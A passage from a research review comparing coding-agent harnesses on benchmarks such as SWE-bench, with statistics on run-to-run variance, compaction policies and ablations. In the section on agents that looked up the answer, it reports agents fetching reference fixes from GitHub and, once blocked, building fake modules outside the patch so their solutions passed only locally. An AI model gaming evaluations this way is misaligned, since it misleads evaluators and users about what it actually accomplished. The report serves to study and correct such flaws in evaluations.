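| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

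Mini-SWE-agent is the best harness for Nemotron and almost useless for gpt-oss-20b. It accepts commands only in the visible part of a reply, and some of gpt-oss-20b's replies contained only reasoning. Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, does best in SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, and its training included transcripts from both. In Codex, Nemotron carried out at least one action on only 155 of 412 tasks.

In this set-up, Codex's prompt told models to edit files with apply_patch, but the list of available tools omitted it in most runs. After the same refusal, gpt-oss-20b tried to use apply_patch again in 91.5% of runs, while Qwen3-Coder did so in 7.7% and found another way to edit more quickly.

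These numbers need some care because Zarzycki replaced 1,007 of the 8,260 runs, mostly after failures, and ran the Gemma row and the DeepSeek Harness column separately from the rest. The test for success is also looser than SWE-bench's, since only one of the tests that failed before has to pass. Still, these problems can't explain differences as large as 2 against 66.

### Whether the best harness stays the best

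Li and colleagues tested whether a harness that works well for a model on one task also works well on others. They used four harnesses, three benchmarks of terminal and professional work, and five models, of which three are open-weight (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and two are closed (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra). For four of the five models, the top harness changed from one benchmark to another.

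This result is weaker than it sounds for the open models. GLM-5.3 did best in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved 27 of the 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, against 26 in the next-best harness. On the same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 6 in its best harness and 5 in the next best. With margins this small, the best harness will change from benchmark to benchmark by chance alone. The reversals between the two closed models are much larger. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 36 tasks to 31, and in Pi it lost by 19 to 38.

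Kimi K3 is the exception among the open models. On all three benchmarks, it scored highest with openJiuwen, an agent framework from which the researchers assembled a coding harness themselves. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solved 18 tasks with openJiuwen, 11 with DeepSeek Harness and 7 with each of the other two harnesses. It did better with openJiuwen than with DeepSeek Harness on eight tasks and worse on one. The 11-point gap between them exceeds the 95% threshold of about 9 points, but that threshold doesn't account for choosing the best pairing after seeing the results.

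Li and colleagues traced Kimi K3's advantage to the way each harness handled errors. In one task, the model had to move a text box in an image. It wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. Pi's shell has no default time limit, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen's shell stopped the same kind of call after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out what had gone wrong, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and finished after 11 minutes.

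OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, which happened in 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly called the editing tool without a required argument. Only one of those 55 runs earned any credit. In Pi, errors in the connection to the provider cut short 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and the study counted them as failures. A harness that reconnects deserves some credit for doing so, but the gap might have been smaller with fewer connection errors.

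A fairer way to test a harness's advantage is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure it on another, as Yao and colleagues did with their ten models. Choosing a separate harness for each model, rather than one for all of them, raised the share of new tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points but hardly changed the mean score. Some of the larger gaps between harnesses on the same model must therefore come from chance, from the particular tasks, or from harnesses that are poor for nearly every model.

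Starace (2026) registered predictions before collecting any data. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared a plain loop with two harnesses that plan first, using five closed models and three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The results confirmed the prediction that at least one model's scores would differ by at least 10 points between harnesses. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where planning helped.

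That figure excludes runs disrupted by a software fault at the provider's end, and it drops to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also ended up with different tools from the other two, contrary to the study's design, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from planning. Starace had expected the planning harness to do best on tasks that involve reading files, but the results contradicted this.

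### What single runs leave open

Apart from Claw-SWE-Bench and the GAIA study, most of these comparisons use one scored run per task in each harness. When several harnesses are compared this way, luck raises the best score and lowers the worst, which widens the gap between them.

A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. As in the earlier example of repeated attempts, suppose the model succeeds on 40% of the tasks half the time and gets the same result on the rest every time. With $n$ tasks and $r$ runs, the standard deviation of the pass rate from run-to-run luck is

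$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.25}{n r}}.$$

If the errors are roughly normal, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is $1.69\sigma$ for three equally good harnesses, $2.06\sigma$ for four and $2.70\sigma$ for seven.

| Comparison | Harnesses | Runs | Observed gap in points | Average gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-flash | 7 | 3 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
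| Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 | 7 | 3 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B (full credit) | 7 | 1 | 16.1 | 5.2 |
| Yao and colleagues, GLM-5.3 (full credit) | 7 | 1 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 Pro (full credit) | 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4 | 4 | 1 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4 | 4 | 1 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
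| Vats and Golev, MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 1 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

The 40% is an assumption, and the true share varies with the model and the benchmark. The gaps in Claw-SWE-Bench and the bad fits are still clearly real, but several of the smaller gaps are about as large as chance would produce. Some models' results vary a lot between runs. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness solved 89% of 45 SWE-bench tasks at least once in four runs, but averaged 71% per run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran three harnesses unchanged and found that switching harnesses changed about as many individual outcomes as rerunning the same one.

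To estimate how much a published model could still improve, it is better to compare the best harness with a middling one than with the worst, because few developers release a model in a harness that barely works with it. This gap is much smaller. In Claw-SWE-Bench, the best harness beat the median one by 4.0 points for GLM 5.1, 5.2 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash. For Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench, the best harness's mean score was 39 points above the worst one's but only 3.4 above a middling one's.

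## Harness swaps compared with repeated runs

The last section's estimate of how much scores vary by luck relied on an assumption about how many tasks a model solves only some of the time. Running the same model on the same tasks in the same harness again measures this variation directly. We need to know how much the score changes between these runs before crediting a harness with a gain.

### Ten runs of the same agent

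In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in all. The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The last section's assumption that 40% of tasks are coin flips gives 1.4 points for 500 tasks, so it was about right for these models.

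The runs varied just as much with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Model servers process requests in changing batches, which alters the rounding in their arithmetic, and a tiny difference can change which word the model produces. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the Django web framework began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

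Temperature also changed the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding. In the same harness, the model scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. If a new harness had a different default temperature, an 11-point gain could easily be mistaken for the effect of better harness design.

The standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, each harness needs about

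$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma = 1.5$, that is 9 runs each for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain. Most of the harness comparisons in the last section used one.

Telling agents apart on a single task takes even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of an agent and an open-weight model, running each 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

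### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han measured harness swaps and reruns in the same experiment. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mostly as released, with the same cap of 300 steps. They served Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B on their own machines and used the other five, including the closed Claude Opus 5.5, through their developers' APIs. Hosted models are a risk for this kind of research because a developer can replace the model behind an API name. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash, and the same name now leads to V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han treat the two as separate models.

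Liu and Han took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, dropped eight whose tests need a public website, and divided the other 492 into two sets. The hard set contains the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take an engineer more than an hour. The large set contains the remaining 447, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the large one.

### Agents that looked up the answer

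Liu and Han first gave the agents web access but had to discard the results. Their audit of the tool calls showed that 312 of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models (71%) had fetched the real fix from GitHub, compared with only 4 of 445 runs with Claude models. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so the two groups may have differed in task difficulty. Still, this 25-point gap is larger than any difference between harnesses in the final results, which came from runs where the agents could reach only the model and a mirror of software packages.

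*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a similar problem with the original SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 account for 16 points on the 731-task benchmark. A harness with a good web search tool could raise the score by that much without making the model any better at programming.

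Blocking the network led some agents to cheat in other ways. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling could not download a software module, they sometimes made a fake one outside the patch. These solutions passed in the agent's container but failed when the graders applied the patch to a clean copy.

### Results on the hard tasks

The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run, out of 45 except where noted.

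| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

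Each harness has the highest average for two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the three harnesses are within 1.5 points of one another. A single run can be misleading. In the first run with HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, but in the second, all three harnesses solved 24 tasks.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed between pass and fail. At the median, a rerun changed 13% of the hard tasks and a harness swap also changed 13%, while switching to a different model changed 26%. No harness reliably did better on particular tasks. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses passed a task in each of the two rounds of runs. The same harness passed both times in five of those cases, and a different one passed each time in the other seven.

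These counts could still miss a real difference. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ in one harness and $q$ in another. Two runs in the first harness disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs in the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run in each disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the swap rate leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

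A harness that raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points on every task would add only one percentage point to the share of changed outcomes, which is too small to notice with 45 tasks.

A much larger dataset does show an excess. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that people delegate to agents, covers 23,760 combinations of model, harness and task, with three runs each. Reruns changed 21.4 to 21.8% of outcomes, and harness swaps changed 24.7 to 24.9%. By the formula above, an excess of 3 points means switching harness typically changes the chance of solving a task by about 18 points. The excess doesn't show whether these changes are gains or losses, and they can cancel out in the average score.

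### What 45 tasks can show, and what 445 can

Only the tasks on which two harnesses disagree carry information about which is better. In the hard set, that is about 6 of 45. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the chance that all six favour the same harness is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03.$$

A split of 6 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.03, just below the usual limit of 0.05. A split of 5 to 1 gives 0.22, and even 5 to 0 gives 0.06. So a significant result needs at least six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, one harness has to win them all. At the average disagreement rate of 14%, 38% of experiments would have fewer than six, and even a harness that never lost a task to its rival would not reach significance in those experiments. Liu and Han calculate that a true gap of 13 points would be significant only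 half the time.

In the large set, the same rate gives about 62 disagreements among 445 tasks. A split of 40 to 22 is then enough, which is a gap of 4 points. The true gap has to be somewhat larger to reach that threshold reliably. If $d$ is the share of tasks with disagreements and $n$ the number of tasks, the gap that a test detects four times in five is roughly

$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

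For the large set, this gives 5.0 points, and the exact calculation gives 5.2. Detecting a 2-point gain with one run per harness would take about 2,700 tasks, more than five times the number in SWE-bench Verified.

### Results on the large set

The next table shows the difference between each pair of harnesses in points, with its 90% interval in brackets. A positive number means the harness named first did better.

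| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

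For eight of the twelve differences, the interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero, so a larger effect in either direction is unlikely. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code (a commercial product) and mini-SWE-agent (a loop of about 100 lines) differ by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

The other four of the twelve differences all involve OpenCode with the two Qwen models. These are the only models whose weights the researchers controlled, so these four differences deserve more attention here than their number suggests.

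Even with 445 tasks, chance can produce a statistically significant difference between harnesses in a single run. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, the gap is 1.8 points and is not significant after correction.

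Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Where OpenCode lost and where it led

OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B is much larger than chance would explain, and the transcripts suggest a cause. OpenCode limits each model response to 32,000 tokens. In 38 runs on the large set, the model was still reasoning when it hit this limit. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue, and 34 of those runs ended there. All but one failed, most without changing any files. Claude Code's limit interrupted the model in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted it to continue, and only one run ended that way.

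Leaving out the tasks on which either harness hit a limit cuts OpenCode's deficit roughly in half, to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han then tried two repairs:

- They raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on the 73 affected tasks. OpenCode solved 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86 with the old limit. The difference falls short of significance ($p = 0.08$).
- They added Claude Code's prompt to continue and reran 41 tasks that had failed after a cut-off or with no files changed. The average pass rate was 63%, compared with 59% for unmodified OpenCode, a difference that could easily be chance.

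The second experiment shows the value of reruns. All 41 tasks had failed the first time, so without a new run of the unmodified harness, the repair would have appeared to raise the pass rate from 0 to 63%, even though most of that gain came from trying again.

OpenCode did best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, solving 27 in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This 14-point lead (90% interval 7 to 23) probably overstates the true effect, because it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks. On the large set, the lead shrinks to under 2 points. Liu and Han don't identify a cause.

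### Differences in cost

The harnesses differed more in cost than in pass rate, though not for every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set and Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard one, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more per run than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as OpenCode in one run and 4.0 times in the other. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

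Part of the cost comes from the text that a harness sends with every request. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But sending less of this text doesn't always make a harness cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each step added to the history, so mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more.

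Providers also charge less for resent text that they have stored from earlier requests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same hosted model cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, with most of the difference due to this discount.

Equal pass rates can also depend on a generous token budget. Liu and Han rescored the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, counting a solution only if the model had written no more than about 7,900 tokens. Pass rates fell from about 83% for all three harnesses to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. They applied the limit only after the run, and the model might have written less if a harness had enforced it.

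### Evidence from other benchmarks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% of the variance to the harness, which corresponds to a spread of 3 points in average pass rate. Averaged over GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, the pass rates were 92.2% in Pi, 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.2% in OpenCode. Nearly all of the spread comes from Inkling's poor result in Pi. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 95.6% or more in every harness, which left little room for improvement.

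The overall effects of task, model and harness leave 65% of the variance unexplained. This remainder is variation on individual tasks, which *SWE-Bench Pro V2* calls task-by-run variation. Each combination of model and harness has only one counted attempt per task, so the analysis can't separate luck from a harness that suits certain tasks.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used private code repositories and recent programming contest problems to guard against leakage. The harness comparison covers two closed models, each run twice per harness on the same 80 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with any provider's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the difference, company harness minus deepagents, run from −10.0 to 7.5 points for Claude and from −4.4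 to 6.9 for GPT-5.5. Arjmandi notes that intervals this wide don't show that the harnesses are equivalent.

The average for Claude may also combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower on repository tasks and 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. The 80 tasks also include an unusually high share on which Claude and GPT-5.5 had disagreed in an earlier round, so the results may not apply to ordinary work.

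Other studies also find small average effects. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, the choice of harness moved the average score by between −0.7 and 0.6 points. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that compared the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Pi across seven models. The harness changed pass rates by a few points but had a much larger effect on cost.

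### What three good harnesses cannot show

Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are all popular and well maintained, so comparing them can't show how much a model loses in a poor harness, or how much a better one might add later. Mini-SWE-agent is about as simple as a harness can be, so its tie with Claude Code suggests that elaborate engineering adds little. The tie doesn't show that a poor harness would do as well, because mini-SWE-agent lets the model run any command and reports the result faithfully, which not every harness does.

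Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open-weight Devstral 2 repeatedly in two harnesses. It averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness they had written themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.5 points in each harness, so chance cannot explain the 29-point gap. Some of the gap may come from different limits on tool calls, which were 500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. At temperature zero, Devstral 2 solved about 60% of the tasks in R2E-Gym at least once in five attempts, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks it usually failed there.

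GLM-5.3-Flash did about equally well in Liu and Han's three harnesses but lost 29 points in Codex in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Claw-SWE-Bench, which includes some weaker harnesses, also found much wider spreads. When Lewis (2026) restricted the context window to about 20,000 tokens in *Same Model, Different Harness*, better handling of old tool results raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

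Averages over many models can hide the effects of harnesses on individual models. *ShellBench* (2026) compares 18 models in five harnesses on everyday tasks. The harnesses' average pass rates are within 2.5 points of one another, but for a typical model the best harness beats the worst by 8.3 points. The published counts imply about 300 tasks with three attempts each. With that sample size, luck alone would produce a gap of about 2.6 points between a model's best and worst harnesses, so most of the 8.3 points reflects how well particular models and harnesses work together.

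Scores can also differ widely between serious harness products. On *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to one called DSH raised its score by 11.0 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.4. The gap was still 8.6 points after excluding every run that hit the time limit. In the same study, switching to a different model within one harness changed the score by only 5 to 6 points.

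## Changing one part of the harness at a time

Swapping harnesses changes every part at once, so even a large gap in scores doesn't show which part caused it. An ablation changes or removes one part and leaves the rest alone. In the ablations with open-weight models, the parts that raise the pass rate do so mostly by keeping a run going until the model has edited some code, and much less by making the edits better.

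### SWE-agent's interface in 2024

Yang and colleagues altered SWE-agent one part at a time and tested GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, on 300 SWE-bench tasks:

| Version of SWE-agent | Pass rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% | |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history instead of the last five tool results | 15.0% | −3.0 |
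| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Plain shell | 11.0% | −7.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to edit files with the shell's text commands, which could mean rewriting a whole file to change a few lines. The score fell slightly below that of the plain shell, so the search commands and file viewer didn't improve the score without the edit command.

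The syntax check stops one mistake from leading to others. The chance of eventually making a successful edit was 90.5%, but it dropped to 57.2% after one failed attempt.

Giving the model more information sometimes lowered its score. One version of the search tool showed matches one by one, like the search box in a text editor, and the model tended to step through all of them until it used up its budget. It scored lower with this tool than with no search tool.

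Some of these drops may be due to chance. If about 14% of tasks change outcome between two versions, as in Liu and Han's experiment, a drop on 300 tasks has to exceed about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the drops in the last four rows are that large. The paper's introduction also reports a gain of 10.7 points over the plain shell, but the shell agent in that comparison had no worked example in its prompt. When both agents have one, the gain is 7.0 points.

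The results also come from a model that solved under a fifth of the tasks. When *CODESTRUCT* (2026) removed a specialised editing tool from an agent running GPT-5-mini, a newer closed model, the agent's score fell by only 1.4 points, but its cost rose by 38.7%. The model could still fix the code by replacing text, but it needed extra turns to repair failed replacements.

### Shortening old tool results

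Lewis ran a harness called Yuj in two configurations. The control shows the model the whole conversation and ends the run when it no longer fits in the context window. The treatment shortens old tool results, watches for repeated work and guards against a few common command errors.

The harness starts shortening older tool results when the prompt reaches half the context window. It keeps the newest four results whole and only the beginning and end of each older one. The length limit for an older result halves each time the number of tool results since it arrived doubles. The harness doesn't change the task or the model's own replies. It keeps the full results in memory and makes no extra model calls.

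Suppose that results aged 4 to 7 may keep $C$ characters each. Those aged 8 to 15 then keep $C/2$, and those aged 16 to 31 keep $C/4$. Each group has twice as many results as the one before, at half the length, so every group takes up at most $4C$ characters. If the halving continues, the old results after $n$ tool calls occupy at most about

$$4C \log_2\!\left(\frac{n}{4}\right)$$

characters. A run that doubles in length adds only another $4C$, whereas in the control the tool output would roughly double. The model's replies still pile up, so a long run can fill the window eventually.

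The detector applies fixed rules to the record of the run. It checks for a command that fails repeatedly in the same way, or for rereading without any edit. When it finds either, the harness points out the repetition and tells the model to try something else. The command safeguards put test commands into the expected form, block forbidden commands and shorten very long software installation output.

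All three mechanisms ran without supervision. In one Django task, the detector flagged a repeated call at turn 32, and the harness prompted the model to change its approach. The harness first shortened a tool result at turn 60, cutting it from 26,684 characters to 512.

Lewis tested a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once per task in each configuration, without network access. The control is a reasonable baseline. With GPT-5.5, it agreed with mini-SWE-agent on 87.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, about as often as two identical runs agreed in Liu and Han's experiment. The results depend heavily on the size of the window:

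| Benchmark | Window in tokens | Tasks | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 183 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 262,144 | 183 | 5 | 5 |

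With the smallest context window on Verified, the treatment solved 34 tasks that the control missed, and the control solved 5 that the treatment missed. With the largest window, 262,144 tokens, those counts were 9 and 10. Hardly any run filled the largest window, so the treatment rarely had a full window to prevent.

The treatment makes up only part of the loss from using a small window. The control solved 59 fewer Verified tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and the treatment reduced that gap by 29. On Pro, it reduced a gap of 70 tasks by 41. These shares are approximate because Lewis ran the window sizes at different times and used an earlier version of the treatment on Pro. Still, a user with enough memory for the large window would gain more from using it than from better handling of a small one.

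Lewis also measured how much a task requires the model to read before its first edit. On Pro, when this reading was about as long as the window, half of the control's runs filled the window before making any edit. With the treatment, half did so when the reading was 2.15 times as long as the window. The treatment also used more computing. On the 169 Verified tasks with the smallest window, it used 6,517 turns and 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 3,280 turns and 37.8 million for the control. Both had the same limit of 480 seconds per task, but the control's runs often ended early because they filled the window.

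FeatureBench, which requires larger new features, is nearly too hard for this model. Even so, the average share of failing tests that a patch fixed rose from 10.5% to 19.6% with the small context window, and from 23.9% to 30.7% with the large one. The second increase is the only sign of a gain with the large window, but it compares an older treatment with a newer control.

### Which part of the package helped

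Lewis tested the treatment as a whole, so the results don't show exactly how much each part contributed to the gain. Shortening is the most likely source. In the 169 Verified runs with the smallest window, shortening occurred in 140, the command safeguards acted in 117, and the detector intervened in only 31. The treatment also produced no gain on Verified with the largest window, even though repeated commands and badly formed test commands can occur there too.

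The same settings, which Lewis did not retune, helped three other open-weight models on the same Verified tasks with the smallest window. A Devstral model went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8-27B from 32 to 54, and a Nemotron model from 16 to 25, though the last gain could be chance ($p = 0.06$).

This is good evidence that the settings suit other models, but weaker evidence that they suit other tasks. Lewis chose the settings during development runs that included the same families of benchmarks, and all three extra models were tested on the same 169 tasks. Lewis also picked the Pro tasks because they require a lot of reading, so the gain over the whole benchmark would probably be smaller. The Pro containers still held their original Git data, a known source of leakage, and the models had more time to come across it in the treatment's longer runs.

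### Five ways to handle a full window

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the parts more cleanly in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They wrote a harness with a fixed loop and varied the compaction policy, whether the agent used a written plan, and whether it had predefined tools or only bash. They ran three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion) on their own machines.

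The study compares five policies:

- No compaction. The run ends with an error when the window is full.
- Deletion. The harness replaces old tool results with a short note that gives their length and suggests rereading the file or rerunning the command.
- Deletion with recall. The harness also saves the deleted text, and the model has a tool for getting it back.
- Summaries. The same model condenses the oldest part of the history in a separate call.
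- Staged compaction. The harness deletes first, with recall available, and asks for a summary only if deletion hasn't freed enough room.

Fan and colleagues tested five policies with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, for 20 settings. Two more settings used staged compaction with the largest window, one without planning and one with only bash. They ran all 22 settings with four models on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, for a total of 176 combinations. Each combination ran once per task.

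After every turn, staged compaction goes through these steps:

1. Add the latest reply and tool result to the history. If the model has asked for a deleted result, read it back from storage.
2. Protect the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns. The recent turns get 30% of the usable window, and at least two of them always stay.
3. If the history has reached 60% of the window, save the bulky tool results between the task and the recent turns, and leave notes in their place.
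4. If the history still fills at least 85% of the window, have the model summarise the oldest of the unprotected turns. The summary has set headings, such as the goal, the files touched, errors and the next step. Later summaries update it.

Suppose the usable window is 100,000 tokens and the history has reached 62,000. The prompt and task take 3,000, the recent turns 29,000 and the older turns 30,000, of which 25,000 are bulky tool results. The harness deletes those results, which brings the history down to about 37,000 tokens plus the notes, and the run continues without a summary. The harness has to summarise only when replies, notes and other text that it can't delete reach 85,000 tokens. The policies that only delete or only summarise take effect only when the history fills 85% of the window.

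### Effects by component and model

The next table gives the change in pass rate, in points, from adding each component. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Benchmark | Change | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral 128B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Staged compaction, 32,000 tokens | +11.8* | +30.8* | +49.2* | +51.2* |
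| Verified | Staged compaction, 64,000 tokens | +5.0* | +7.8* | +34.0* | +13.2* |
| Verified | Staged compaction, 96,000 tokens | +0.8 | +3.8 | +15.8* | +2.4 |
| Verified | Staged compaction, 128,000 tokens | +0.4 | +3.8 | +6.0* | +1.2 |
| Verified | Written plan | +11.6* | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Verified | Predefined tools instead of bash only | +15.0* | +1.6 | −3.6* | +23.2* |
| Terminal-Bench | Staged compaction, 32,000 tokens | +11.2* | +2.2 | +4.5 | +21.3* |
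| Terminal-Bench | Staged compaction, 64,000 tokens | +2.2 | +5.6 | +14.6* | +7.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Staged compaction, 96,000 tokens | +1.1 | +6.7 | +11.2* | +2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Staged compaction, 128,000 tokens | +2.2 | +2.2 | +10.1* | +2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Written plan | +4.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Predefined tools instead of bash only | +10.1* | +4.5 | −5.6 | −6.7 |

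Compaction works by preventing runs from ending too soon. On Verified without compaction, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smallest context window, and most ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code. At the largest window, 8.7% overflowed. With any of the four compaction policies, no run overflowed at any window size. The runs became longer, but the model divided its time between searching, fixing and testing in much the same way.

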